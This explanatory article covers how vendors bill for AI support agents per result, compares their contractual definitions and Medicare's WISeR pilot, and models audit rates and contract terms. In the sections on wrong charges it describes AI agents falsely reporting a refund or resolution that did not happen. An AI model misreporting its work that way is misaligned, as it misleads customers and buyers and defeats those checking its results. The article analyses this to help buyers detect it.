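# Verifying claimed results when AI agents are paid per result

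## What does it mean to pay an AI agent per result?

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task in several steps, acting on other software as it goes. A plain chatbot returns text. An agent on a shop's support desk can look up an order, read the returns policy, instruct the payment system to send money back, and then write to the customer about it. For ordinary software, a specification relates an input to an output. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a proposal for writing specifications for agents, replaces the output with a whole trajectory,

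$$\tau = (s_0, a_1, o_1, s_1, \dots, y)$$

in which each $s$ is a state of the agent's surroundings (the order database, for instance), each $a$ is a step the agent proposes, each $o$ is the response that comes back, and $y$ is the final decision and the reply to the user. One request can have several acceptable endings, including a justified refusal or a handover to a human. Note that $y$ and the last $s$ are different things. "Your refund is on its way" belongs to $y$. Whether the payment database has a matching row is a fact about $s$. A bill can rest on $y$ alone, and most of the trouble with paying for results starts there.

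Outcome-based pricing means that the company supplying the agent (the vendor) charges the organisation using it (the buyer) for each completed result, instead of per user, per hour or per unit of computing. The contract defines what counts as a result, such as a support conversation that ends with the problem solved, and the vendor can bill for every event that fits the definition. The end customer, such as a person who wrote in about a refund, has no contract with the vendor but is often the only one who knows whether the problem was solved.

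The pricing units differ most visibly when the agent fails:

| Unit of charge | What the vendor counts | Charge for a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| User, or "seat" | Employees with a login | The fee is the same either way |
| Token | Fragments of text the model reads and writes | Full price of the text |
| Conversation | Sessions opened | Full price |
| Action | Single steps, such as a database lookup | Full price of each step |
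| Result | Events that meet the contract's definition | Nothing |

Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, has moved through most of the pricing models in this table, from the top down. It launched its agent product, Agentforce, at $2 per conversation, whether or not the agent solved anything. Buyers found this expensive and impossible to forecast, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works*. Salesforce then moved to credits at about 10 cents per action, charged even when the action fails. Since July 2026 it has also offered a ready-made support agent priced per resolution. Salesforce charges nothing for that agent when the end customer asks for a human or gives negative feedback.

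Intercom, a maker of customer-service software, charged per result from the start when it launched its support agent, Fin, in 2023. According to Stripe, the payments company whose software handles Fin's billing, per-user pricing would have reduced Intercom's income if Fin worked well, because a support department of 1,000 people might then need only 200. Stripe also says buyers did not want to pay per conversation for a product that might not work.

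Economists would describe the choice of what to pay for as a problem of moral hazard, in which the payer cannot see the effort of the party doing the work. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) points out that per-token payment rewards wordiness and that a flat subscription rewards settling for lower quality to save costs. Payment for performance removes both incentives if someone can measure performance. The paper acknowledges that measuring it is difficult because the evaluation is often done by AI, and is noisy and costly.

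The arithmetic shows how much hangs on that measurement. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) models a firm that uses AI to fix software. Under token pricing the provider bills for tokens and the firm keeps the value of the working fixes, less that bill and an employee's salary. Under outcome pricing the provider earns

$$\phi M V y$$

where $M$ is the number of fixes attempted, $V$ the value of a fix, $y$ (here a rate, unlike the reply above) the share that pass verification, and $\phi$ the provider's cut, which the paper sets at 0.20. Take 100 attempts worth $50 each. If 60% pass, the provider earns $600. At 70% it earns $700, and it earns the extra $100 whether the agent got better or somebody merely counted more generously. The paper limits $M$ to what human reviewers have time to check, so its $y$ has people behind it. In the support contracts that Fin and Zendesk publish, the vendor's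 own software supplies the number.

Outcome-based pricing also shifts the risk of failure to the vendor. A vendor that spends $c$ on each attempt and succeeds with probability $p$ must charge at least $c/p$ per success to break even. If an attempt costs 30 cents and half of them succeed, that is 60 cents. The Next Web gives this extra charge for failures as the reason that prices per resolution are near a dollar rather than a cent.

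### How common it is

The best adoption figures come from the investment firm ICONIQ, which surveys executives at software companies that build AI products. In its *2026 State of AI Report* (2026), 23% of companies used outcome-based pricing, up from 18% six months before. Consumption-based pricing, which charges for tokens and actions, rose from 35% to 42%. Subscriptions were still the most common at 57%, according to *The Builder's Economy* (2026), SaaStr's summary of the survey, which covered about 305 executives in the second quarter of 2026.

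Those shares overlap because the average company combines 1.7 pricing models, so a company in the 23% may earn most of its money from subscriptions. The latest rise could be due to chance. If both rounds surveyed about 300 randomly selected respondents, chance alone would produce a gap of five points or more about one time in eight. The longer trend is stronger evidence, because SaaStr's *The Execution Era of AI* puts the share at 2% in the second quarter of 2025. These figures all describe sellers. For buyers, The Next Web cites a May survey by the research firm Futurum Group in which 27% preferred outcome-based pricing and 43% preferred to pay by consumption.

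Paying per result has become established in customer support, where the scale is already large. Stripe reports more than a million Fin resolutions a week, so an error of one percentage point in the count would mean about 10,000 wrong charges every week. In June, Salesforce (2026) announced that it would buy Fin, formerly Intercom, for about $3.6 billion. Dina (2026) reported in *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal* that the deal had closed by September.

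Zendesk, a rival support platform, has charged for automated resolutions since August 2024. In November 2026 it introduced a plan with no per-user fees. The buyer sets an "Outcome Budget", and Zendesk charges against it, from $0.99 per customer issue and from $0.15 per back-office task. *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service* (Tutova, 2026) reports that the plan is in early access and that Zendesk still sells its seat-based plans. Zendesk evaluates each outcome itself and counts a customer issue when it is resolved "whether by AI, a human, or both", so the buyer's own staff can produce a billable result.

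The evidence is weaker for OpenAI. On August 30, 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported that the company had in recent months let some major customers pay only when its AI works, for tasks such as handling support requests. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs* notes that the report cites a single source. OpenAI has not announced the arrangement, and its terms and prices are unknown. The report is plausible, though, because OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* lists outcome-based pricing among the business models the company expects to emerge.

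Some vendors want to charge for results much further from the agent's own work. Dong Jing reported in the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn that Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, would like to collect $2 because the software earned the buyer $20 or $40. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, promises business customers credits of up to $10 million if the engineering work it delivers is worth less than they paid.

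### One refund, from message to invoice

Suppose a woman buys a kettle online, it arrives cracked, and on Monday at noon she asks the shop's chat window for her $40 back. The shop uses Fin on its published terms. Somebody, or some piece of software, makes a decision about the count at each of these points:

1. Before she ever writes, the shop's staff have decided which requests the agent may handle and what the refund policy is. The agent matches her message to that policy and judges that she qualifies.
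2. The agent sends a refund instruction to the payment system, which returns a response. The agent has to interpret it. "Accepted" may mean only that the instruction has joined a queue.
3. The agent writes that it has refunded the $40. Fin's software treats this message as an answer. Had the agent's last message been a greeting or a clarifying question, no charge could follow.
4. She replies, or doesn't. "Ok thanks" makes a confirmed resolution. If she leaves and stays silent for 24 hours, Fin records an assumed resolution, meaning one that the vendor infers from the fact that she stopped writing. A request for a human would have made the conversation free. Software makes the call on what her words meant.
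5. On Tuesday the vendor's system sends a usage event to a billing meter at Stripe. The meter adds up events. It has no means of testing them.
6. At the end of the billing period the shop receives an invoice on which the kettle is one unit in a total, at $0.99 each. Someone in accounts approves it. If she later returns to the same conversation for more help, Fin deducts the charge, even across billing periods.

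The shop makes the decisions at the first and last steps, the customer makes one in between (possibly by doing nothing), and the vendor's software makes the rest. The published billing rule doesn't require anyone to check the payment system after step 2. Card refunds commonly take several days to appear on a statement, so the customer's silence at noon on Tuesday is almost no evidence of whether she got her money.

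Zendesk's procedure is stricter at step 4. Zendesk waits 72 hours, has a language model read the conversation, and bills only if the model finds the request satisfactorily resolved. This should catch cases where a customer left with her question unanswered. It would help less with the kettle refund, because the text is the same whether the money moved or the refund failed and the agent wrote "refunded" anyway.

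Customers may also play a smaller part in this. Tom Eggemeier, Zendesk's chief executive, told Tutova that conversations between AI agents could be the majority of interactions next year. His company sells the product, which may bias his forecast, but if he is even partly right, the "ok thanks" at step 4 will often come from another program.

### Four ways a billed result can be wrong

An agent may report a result that did not happen. For example, a refund instruction times out and the agent reports success, but the payment database shows no refund. That database is the system of record, which holds the authoritative state of the transaction. A claim of completion that contradicts this record is a false success. In a milder version, the agent makes no false statement. It gives a useless answer, and the customer gives up and closes the window. According to Fin's help page, Fin bills this as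 an assumed resolution unless its software detects the frustration and hands the customer over to a person.

A result can happen without meeting the definition that makes it billable. For example, a customer may have received her $40 refund but asked for a human during the conversation, which makes the conversation free under Fin's terms. The vendor's system may also have sent two usage events for one conversation when the terms allow only one charge.

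The result happened, but the agent did not cause it. The courier had already logged the kettle as damaged, the shop's order system had refunded it overnight, and the agent only reported the refund. It is much harder to tell whether the agent caused the result once vendors charge for revenue. Stripe warns in guidance quoted by Dong that a rise in sales may come from product changes, marketing campaigns or the season, and that buyers may dispute the credit unless the contract settles it.

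The result happened but was undone a week later, when the customer's bank sent the money back because she had closed the card. Fin's deduction applies when the customer returns to the same conversation. The rule does not mention a customer who telephones the shop instead.

If an inflated count means a bill with more results than the contract's definition allows, only some of these cases qualify. The duplicate charge does, but the customer who gave up in silence doesn't, because the definition covers her case. The overnight refund may not qualify either. A shop that finds many cases the definition allows has a bad contract and can't claim its money back.

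### Why the invoice looks the same whatever went wrong

A wrong charge can start as an honest error. Software may misread "ok thanks for nothing" as thanks, or a network fault may send an event twice. Vendors also make simple mistakes. Fin's help page lists the cost of a month with 100 resolutions as $99.50, but the prices on the same page ($49 for the first 50, then $0.99 each) add up to $98.50. Readers can find this error by redoing the arithmetic, since the page gives both the prices and the quantity, but that wouldn't reveal an error in the quantity itself.

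A wrong charge can also begin with a false report by the agent. The vendor's staff have done nothing dishonest and may not know the report is false. Their system handled the agent's message and the customer's silence the same way it always does, and issued a charge.

The vendor may also inflate the count on purpose. It could invent events, or it could do something subtler, such as making the option to reach a human hard to find, or learning that the agent reports too many successes and not fixing it. The last method closely resembles the honest cases, and proving intent would require the vendor's internal messages because the invoice wouldn't show it.

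In all three cases the billing meter receives the same kind of event and adds the same 99 cents, and the shop sees a quantity and a price. But a duplicate calls for a corrected bill, a false report calls for a repair to the agent, and deliberate inflation calls for a lawyer and probably a new vendor. Zendesk now gives buyers a table of the individual resolutions behind the total, which should help them find duplicates and conversations that visibly ended badly. For the kettle, the shop still has to check its own payment records for the $40.

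## What do today's contracts count as a result?

The vendors' published definitions count a result when there are signs that the customer's problem has probably gone away: the customer said thanks, stopped writing, or never had to be handed to staff. Craig Durr, an industry analyst quoted in TechTarget's *Outcome-based AI pricing hits a measurement problem*, says the vendors have little choice, because the only person who knows whether the problem is gone has already left. There is no standard set of signs and each vendor has picked its own, so a $0.50 result from one company and a $2 result from another may not be the same product.

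### Fin: silence and some handovers

Fin charges $0.99 for an assumed resolution, the same as for a confirmed one, even if the customer left in frustration. Fin's help page advises buyers to write escalation rules to reduce such charges, which leaves buyers to do the work of preventing them.

Fin bills per "outcome", which includes procedure handoffs, at $0.99 each, as well as resolutions. A procedure is a series of steps that the buyer sets up for the agent, such as asking for the order number, asking for a photo of the damage and then passing the case to the returns team. If Fin completes the steps and hands the customer over as instructed, the fee applies even though a person still has to solve the problem.

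There is a reasonable case for this charge. Durr describes the opposite unfairness, in which an agent identifies the customer, finds the order, cuts a 15-minute job to two minutes and earns nothing. But Fin seems to draw the line in an odd place. It charges for a handover if the instruction belongs to a particular procedure, but not if the customer asked for a person or the handover was triggered by an escalation rule that the buyer set for the whole account. Two shops could therefore give Fin much the same instruction in different settings menus and receive different bills.

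Fin's deduction for a customer who comes back applies only if she returns to the same conversation. If she opens a new conversation about the same cracked kettle and stops replying again, the shop can pay twice for the same problem.

### Zendesk: a language model reads the silence

Durr says that Zendesk counts 72 hours of silence as a resolution, which leaves out the language model's check that follows. Since May 2026 Zendesk has sorted the conversations in which its agent did something useful into three tiers:

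- An assisted escalation is one where the agent helped but a person finished the job.
- A contained resolution is one where the customer didn't come back, but the model did not confirm that she got what she needed.
- A verified resolution is one that passed the model's check.

Zendesk bills only for verified resolutions, at $1.50 each for buyers who commit in advance and $2.00 for those who don't, according to TechTarget. The plan it introduced in November, with its "Outcome Budget", is less strict about who did the work. Atlassian, which makes project and help-desk software, has a similar rule. It charges $1.00 when the agent has given a complete answer and a language model judges the conversation resolved, according to its *Manage usage for AI agent resolutions*. Both rules should be fairer than a timer alone, but only to the extent that the model judges well.

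The same change in May altered a number that doesn't appear on the bill. Zendesk shows each buyer an automated resolution rate, the share of conversations that the agent handled by itself. With $V$ for verified resolutions, $C$ for contained ones and $N$ for all conversations, Zendesk (2026) replaced

$$\frac{V}{N} \quad\text{with}\quad \frac{C+V}{N}$$

Suppose a shop has 1,000 conversations, of which 500 are verified, 200 are contained and 300 are neither. Its rate was 50% under the old formula and is 70% under the new one, though the agent hasn't improved and the bill hasn't changed. The extra 20 points are the 200 contained conversations, which the model did not confirm.

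Zendesk warned buyers that their rate might increase. It also relabelled up to two years of past conversations, so the dashboard may show a smooth line where an old saved report shows a much lower number for the same period. This matters if a manager uses the rate to decide whether to renew.

Zendesk does now show the contained count as a separate figure, and a high count is a useful warning that the agent may be leaving people without an answer. Buyers can also open a single conversation and see which tier Zendesk gave it and why, so they have much more to check than an invoice total.

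### HubSpot, Salesforce and Sierra

In April 2026 HubSpot, which sells marketing and customer-service software, stopped charging $1.00 for every conversation and began charging $0.50 for each resolved one. The company says its agent resolves 65% of conversations, which would make the average cost about 33 cents per conversation.

HubSpot's price is low, and so is its standard for a resolution. It counts a conversation as resolved if the agent sent at least one reply that shared a source (such as a help article) or performed an action (such as a password reset), and no "qualifying" handover to a person followed within 72 hours of the visitor's last response. The visitor's opinion of the reply doesn't count, so a conversation can be counted as resolved when someone receives a link to the wrong article and gives up. HubSpot also counts a resolution when the agent assesses a sales lead, even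 if it judges the lead "not qualified".

HubSpot has changed its wording since the switch. An earlier version of its help page counted the 72 hours from the last message, and any handover in that time cancelled the resolution. Now the 72 hours can start earlier if the agent wrote last, and only a qualifying handover cancels the resolution. Each edit probably affects few conversations, but both favour HubSpot, and the price on the front page hasn't changed.

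Salesforce waits the shortest time before counting a silent customer as resolved. Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* reports the formal definition given by Prasad Raje, the executive in charge of Salesforce's service agents. A session of the ready-made Help Agent is a billable resolution if it has at least two turns of messages, the customer's final feedback is not explicitly negative, and the session ends either without a handover to a person or with explicitly positive feedback. A customer who says nothing more counts as resolved after two hours in a chat or 10 minutes on a voice call. The price is $2, or 400 of the company's credits, a figure that also appears in Salesforce's *Flex Credits Rate Card* (2026).

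At the launch, Salesforce promised no charge if the customer "walks away unhappy". Under Raje's definition, that promise holds only if the customer tells the agent they are unhappy before leaving. Martin asked about a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, and Raje replied that Salesforce can't see why someone closes a tab. The launch statement also promised no charge when the customer asks for a human, but the last condition could allow a charge if the customer then gives good feedback.

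Raje said that in a dispute Salesforce can supply session counts and full transcripts to show that it applied the rules correctly. Those records would settle whether a session had two turns, but they wouldn't help a shop that thinks the rules count the wrong thing.

Sierra, which builds customer-service agents for large companies, does not publish a price or a definition of a result. According to its *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*, Sierra and each buyer agree in advance on what counts, which can be a resolved conversation, a cancellation the agent talked the customer out of, or an extra sale. Sierra does not charge for unresolved or escalated conversations "in most cases", and the exceptions would be in the contract. For simple work, such as greeting customers and routing them to the right team, it may suggest charging per conversation instead.

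The advantage of negotiated terms is that a buyer could insist that a refund counts only when it appears in the payment database. None of the published definitions require that, and outsiders can't tell whether any of Sierra's customers have insisted on it.

| Vendor | Price per result | Silence before it counts | Other main condition | Can a handover to staff still be billable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
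| Fin | $0.99 | 24 hours | The agent gave an answer | Yes, if the buyer's procedure ends in one |
| Zendesk (verified tier) | $1.50 or $2.00 | 72 hours | A language model finds the request satisfied | No |
| HubSpot | $0.50 | 72 hours | The agent shared a source or performed an action | Yes, if it comes late or does not "qualify" |
| Salesforce | $2.00 | 2 hours in chat, 10 minutes by voice | Two turns, no explicitly negative feedback | Yes, if the final feedback is positive |
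| Sierra | Negotiated | Negotiated | Negotiated | Usually not |

### Complaints on Intercom's forum

A customer-support manager who posts on Intercom's forum as bosbeest described how these rules affect a buyer in a long thread, *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* (2025). The account is anecdotal and concerns an older version of Fin. The manager's company makes photo booths for museums and theme parks. In one case, Fin gave a stressed customer a wrong answer with several steps to try. Support staff saw the error and stepped in at once, because visitors were queuing at the booth. Fin then billed for a resolution, since the customer had received an answer and had not asked for a person. During a server outage, staff wrote to every affected customer straight away, and by bosbeest's account each of those replies cost a dollar.

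Intercom's reason for the rule, which bosbeest reports and partly accepts, is that without it a buyer's staff could step in after every correct answer, before the customer had time to say thanks, and the buyer would never pay. Both buyer and seller can therefore abuse the count. Another forum user suggested letting staff cancel the charge and having Intercom investigate any account that did so too often. Intercom's engineers suggested better help articles and, for outages, switching Fin off.

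At a product event on May 21, 2025, Intercom announced that a conversation would no longer count as a billable resolution if a staff member replied after Fin. Six days later, in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, bosbeest (2025) thanked Intercom for the change but said the statistics still seemed wrong. Intercom's staff replied that the announcement had been a mistake and that the old rule still applied. bosbeest pointed out that the announcement had been on a huge slide next to the chief product officer. The old rule is still on Fin's help page.

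The same post contains the only count in the dispute. Over four weeks, Fin took part in 40 tickets and marked 16 as resolved, a reported rate of 40%. bosbeest read them and judged that Fin had not solved nine of the 16. That leaves seven resolutions, or 17.5% of the 40 tickets (the post says 12.5%, apparently a slip). If Fin billed for all 16, the company paid $15.84, or about $2.26 per solved problem.

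That error rate can't fairly be applied to other buyers, because the sample is tiny, the judge was an annoyed customer, and photo booths in crowded venues are hard to support from a help article. Others in the earlier thread were content with Fin, and one reported that confirmed resolutions had risen from 15% to almost 30% after Fin began learning from the company's past conversations. The billing rule is better supported, because Intercom confirmed it in writing. Relying on what a vendor's staff say can be risky. One user in the thread recalled hearing on a call with Intercom that it doesn't bill if the customer reaches a staff member within 24 hours, even on a different ticket, but the help page promises a deduction only for the same conversation.

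### The same 10,000 conversations under three definitions

This invented example shows how much the bill depends on how a result is defined, even when the price stays at $0.99 per result. A shop has 10,000 conversations in a month. Staff take over 3,000 of them. In 2,500, the customer confirms that the agent solved the problem. In the other 4,500, the customer stops replying without saying whether the problem is solved, and in 1,500 of those it isn't.

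| What the contract counts | Billable results | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed only | 2,500 | $2,475 |
| Confirmed plus silence | 7,000 | $6,930 |
| Problems truly solved | 5,500 | $5,445 |

Counting silence as a solved problem adds $1,485 to the shop's bill and raises the effective price of each problem actually solved from $0.99 to $1.26. If 600 of the 3,000 handovers were also billable as procedure handoffs, as they could be with Fin, the bill would rise by another $594.

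Paying only for confirmed results is less accurate, however, and errs in the other direction. The vendor would go unpaid for 3,000 problems it had solved, because most satisfied people don't write back. If $u$ is the unsolved share of the 4,500 silent conversations, counting them all as solved produces $4{,}500u$ wrong charges, and counting none of them leaves $4{,}500(1-u)$ solved problems unpaid. Counting silence is more accurate whenever $u$ is below one half. Here $u$ is one third, so the vendor has a decent argument for counting it.

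A shop that knew $u$ could accept the loose definition and negotiate the price instead. At about 78 cents per counted result, it would pay the right total. But the shop can't work out $u$ from the invoice, and $u$ can change. Suppose the agent gets worse and half of the silent customers now leave with their problem unsolved. The bill is still $6,930, but the price per solved problem has risen to $1.46 under the same contract.

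### Medicare pays for refusals

Outside customer support, the US government has a much more elaborate contract of this type. Medicare, the government health insurance mainly for people over 65, is running a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states from January 2026 to the end of 2031. In each state, a technology company uses AI to review doctors' requests for treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as steroid injections in the spine, and the result it is paid for is a refusal. If a doctor treats the patient without asking first, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

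For a refused request, the company earns

$$P = 0.25 \times B\,(1-d)\,q$$

according to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), from the agency that runs Medicare. $B$ is Medicare's average spending on that treatment in the area, $d$ is the share of such claims in the state that Medicare already refused as medically unnecessary in 2025, and $q$ is a multiplier for quality. The discount $d$ is there so that the company doesn't collect for savings Medicare was making anyway. If $B$ is $4,000, $d$ is 10% and $q$ is 1, a refusal earns $900. An approval earns nothing.

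The quality adjustment is small. A company that scores at least 85% on measures such as accuracy and timeliness keeps the full amount, one that scores from 60% to 84% keeps 95%, and one below 60% keeps 90%. So the worst performer would still earn $810 for the refusal above, and could make up the difference with about 11% more refusals. CMS can also impose heavier penalties, including withholding payment and ending the contract. A licensed clinician must also review every refusal. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* says there will be regular audits of whether decisions match Medicare's coverage rules, but doesn't give the share of decisions auditors will check.

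CMS is in a stronger position than a shop that buys Fin because it counts the results itself. It determines which refusals qualify, can compare the company's data with Medicare's own claims records, and waits at least 120 days after each quarter before settling payment. The company earns nothing for a refusal if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and gets approval, or if an appeal succeeds. If the appeal succeeds after CMS has paid, CMS takes the money back. CMS also pays only once for the same patient and treatment within that 120-day window. It may advance half of the expected payment before the resubmission period ends.

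The company still benefits when a doctor or patient gives up after a wrong refusal. No resubmission or appeal will cancel the refusal, so CMS pays the company as if it had been right. Only the clinician's review or an audit could catch the error. Hanson notes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that the regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims don't have this incentive, because Medicare pays them for the cost of their reviews.

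The first months went badly. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) released more than 800 pages of records that the writers' organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had sued to get. According to Hanson, letters in the records show that CMS confronted four of the six companies between January and March. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the limit was three. In Arizona, the company had sent no decision letters at all. CMS told the company in Washington state that its "denial patterns" raised questions, and threatened to withhold payment from the one in Ohio because its web portal was late.

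The New Jersey and Arizona companies blamed a rushed start and said they had fixed most of the problems. Hanson points out that the letters don't establish that any patient lost necessary care. But they are relevant to the count, because a doctor who never receives a refusal letter is unlikely to contest the refusal in time.

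## When does overcounting pay, and which contract terms prevent it?

Medicare itself counts the refusals it pays for, while a shop on Fin's or Salesforce's terms relies on a count from the company that bills it. Economists have modeled these two situations separately since the 1970s, and the remedies differ.

### Hidden effort and hidden results

When effort is hidden, the buyer sees the result but not the work behind it. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) gives the example of a repairman whose work the owner can't watch. How long a machine runs before it breaks down depends on both his effort and luck. Both sides know when the machine stops, so the owner can tie the repairman's pay to the running time, though the repairman then bears some of the bad luck. Holmstrom proves that any extra information about the effort, however imperfect, allows a contract that is better for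 both sides.

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, models a firm that privately learns how much a project earned, while its investor can find out only through a costly audit. Economists call this costly state verification. Without an audit, the payment can't depend on the firm's earnings, because the firm would always report whichever figure meant the smallest payment. Townsend used this to explain ordinary debt, in which the firm repays a fixed sum however well it did, and the investor audits only if the firm says it can't pay.

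Per-result billing has some of both problems. A vendor may quietly run a cheaper model, which is hidden effort. But a shop may not notice that a refund never arrived, whereas the owner of the machine notices when it stops. The shop relies on a number reported by the vendor, so Townsend's model is the closer fit.

His argument implies that if nobody checks the count, a vendor that cares only about income will report every conversation as resolved, and the shop will in effect be paying per conversation. The published definitions prevent the crudest overcounting, since a shop can see whether a conversation had two turns or ended with a member of staff. They give much less protection where the vendor's software decides what a customer meant.

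Unlike Townsend's firm, which gains by reporting too little, the vendor is tempted to report too much. A shop worried about overcounting should therefore check the results the vendor claims, and can ignore the conversations the vendor didn't bill for.

### How often a buyer has to check

Suppose a false claim earns the vendor $v$ if nobody checks it. The shop checks a random share $p$ of all claims (the audit rate). If it catches a false one, the vendor returns $v$ and pays a penalty $F$ on top. The vendor's expected gain from the false claim is

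$$(1-p)\,v - p\,F$$

Not making the claim earns nothing. Honesty therefore pays at least as well when

$$p \ge \frac{v}{v+F}$$

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, use the same condition in a more general model with many claimants reporting to one auditor. They mention two real penalties, which require different detection rates. Virginia charges a driver who evades a toll the unpaid toll plus up to $100, so for a $1 toll the state would need to catch about 1% of evaders. China fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their turnover from the illegal sale, so it would need to catch between 10% and 20% of them.

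For a shop with 10,000 claimed results a month at $1 each, the penalty makes an enormous difference to the cost of checking. Assume that one check takes a few minutes of someone's time and costs $3:

| Penalty beyond the refund | Audit rate needed | Checks per month | Cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | 10,000 | $30,000 |
| $9 | 10% | 1,000 | $3,000 |
| $99 | 1% | 100 | $300 |

With a refund and no penalty, the shop would spend $30,000 on checking a $10,000 bill. Random checks cost less because a vendor that can't predict which claims the shop will check has to treat every claim as risky. Townsend found that random checking could leave both sides better off than under his own fixed rule, and he called this a major criticism of the rule.

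Even the $9 penalty may be too small to be useful. If 5% of claims would be false without any checks, the shop loses $500 a month, so spending $300 to prevent that makes sense but spending $3,000 doesn't. In the model by Das and his co-authors, the auditor weighs the cost of checking against the damage from false reports, and may do best to tolerate some lying. They also prove that a higher penalty or a cheaper audit never makes the auditor worse off.

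A fixed penalty works badly when prices vary. With a $9 penalty, the audit rate needed to make overcounting unprofitable is under 2% for a 15-cent back-office task, 18% for a $2 resolution, and 99% for a refusal that could earn a WISeR company $900. If the penalty is nine times the price, the required audit rate is 10% for all three.

The formula assumes that a vendor will cheat when it is profitable. Many vendors won't, but their agents can still make false claims by mistake, such as reporting a refund after the payment system timed out. A vendor can make its billing software wait for confirmation from the payment system, and it has a reason to pay for that work if the penalty applies to every false claim, whatever the cause. If the penalty covered only deliberate fraud, the vendor would be free to ignore the agent's mistakes.

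### Imperfect checks and limited penalties

Checks miss things. If a check catches a false claim with probability $q$, the condition becomes

$$p\,q \ge \frac{v}{v+F}$$

With a $9 penalty, the shop has to check 20% of claims instead of 10% if its checks catch only half of the false ones. With a refund and no penalty, even checking every claim isn't enough, because the vendor keeps the money from each false claim the checks miss. For the kettle refund, $q$ is close to zero if the checker reads only the conversation and not the payment records, and no realistic penalty can make up for that.

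*Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) shows that the penalty needed to deter a false report depends on the gain from it divided by the chance of detecting it, so the false claim with the largest gain isn't always the most dangerous to the buyer. For example, a checker might always spot a duplicate charge worth $2 but spot a false "resolved" worth $1 only one time in ten. If the shop checked every claim, the duplicate charge would require a total repayment of $2, and the false "resolved" would require $10. The paper concludes that where detection is rare, the parties must improve the checking or accept a risk that no financial bond can cover.

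Checkers also flag honest claims by mistake. When the audit rate is exactly at the minimum, $p(v+F)$ equals $v$, so a vendor whose valid claims fail 2% of checks loses two cents per dollar on average. The average loss is the same for a $9 penalty as for a $99 one, although the higher penalty makes individual losses rarer and larger. The vendor will presumably add the average loss to its price.

A shop would struggle to get the $99 penalty, although it looks like good value in the table. American and English courts generally refuse to enforce a contract term that punishes a breach out of proportion to the interest it protects. Vendors' standard terms often cap their liability, and a small vendor may have no money to pay. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen expect that if a few AI providers dominate the market, only buyers with enough market power to set their own terms will be able to negotiate outcome-based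 pricing. A shop that signs up for Fin online gets a deduction when a customer comes back, but the published rule adds no penalty.

If the buyer can't raise $F$, it can lower $v$. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, study someone who divides money or goods among claimants and can audit only some of them. The best scheme combines targeted random audits with changes to what claimants receive. A shop could similarly pay less for an unverified result than for one that passed a check.

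The buyer also has to carry out the checks, and *Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017) explains why it may not. Once the report is in, a costly audit may no longer be worth it for the buyer, and others can't easily tell whether the buyer has stuck to a random audit policy. If the shop can recover only the dollar it paid for a false $1 claim, a $3 check always loses money. With a $9 penalty payable to the shop, a perfect check recovers $10 from a false claim, so checking breaks even only if 30% of claims are false. A vendor that expects the shop to check only when checking is profitable can let false claims rise towards 30%. With a $99 penalty, the figure is 3%. The shop therefore needs a way to commit to checking in advance, such as a program that draws the sample each month or a contract with an outside firm to do the checks.

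### What each contract term does

Each of the usual contract terms affects part of this condition. None changes the definition of a result, so they won't remove a charge that a loose definition allows.

**Audit rights** allow $p$ to be above zero, but a right to inspect the vendor's records has limited use if the evidence is somewhere else. Zendesk's list of individual resolutions and the transcripts that Salesforce offers in a dispute both describe conversations, and the shop already holds its own payment records. The shop most needs the vendor to provide an identifier that links each charge to an order number.

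**Clawback windows**, the periods in which a buyer can demand its money back, affect $q$. A failed card refund may take a week or two to come to light. If the vendor's count becomes final after 24 hours, the shop is very unlikely to catch that failure in time, but with a 60-day window, a shop that compares its records should find nearly all such failures. Medicare's 120-day period for resubmitted requests works the same way. A clawback alone only returns the payment, so $F$ is still zero and the vendor loses nothing by trying to overcount.

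**Holdbacks** help the shop collect what the vendor owes under the other terms. The shop withholds part of each bill, say 10%, until the checks are finished. The penalty stays the same size, but a shop already holding $1,000 of the vendor's money doesn't have to sue for it or hope that the vendor stays solvent. Medicare's delay in settling WISeR payments is a strong version of this.

**Shifting the audit's cost** to the vendor when errors reach a set threshold adds to $F$. American internet radio stations have long worked under such a rule for the royalties they owe on recordings. Like AI vendors, the stations report their own usage, but they gain by reporting too little rather than too much. Under the federal rules, whoever demands an audit pays for it, unless the auditor finds an underpayment of 10% or more, in which case the station pays. The threshold is a weakness, because an AI vendor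 under a 10% rule could inflate every bill by 9%, or $900 on a $10,000 monthly bill, and never pay for an audit.

**Extrapolation** applies the error rate in a sample to the whole bill. Suppose the shop checks 200 of its 10,000 claims, chosen at random, and 10 of them are false. Without extrapolation the vendor returns $10. With it, the vendor returns 5% of the bill, or $500, so each false claim in the sample costs it $50. That is equivalent to a refund plus a $49 penalty, for which the formula gives a minimum audit rate of 2%, and 2% is what the shop checked. The match holds at any audit rate, because a false claim that the shop catches costs the vendor $v/p$, and the expected cost is

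$$p \times \frac{v}{p} = v$$

The vendor gains $v$ from a false claim and loses $v$ on average in refunds, so it makes no profit from false claims even without a fine. If the sample is small, the refund will be too high in some months and too low in others, but it will be correct on average.

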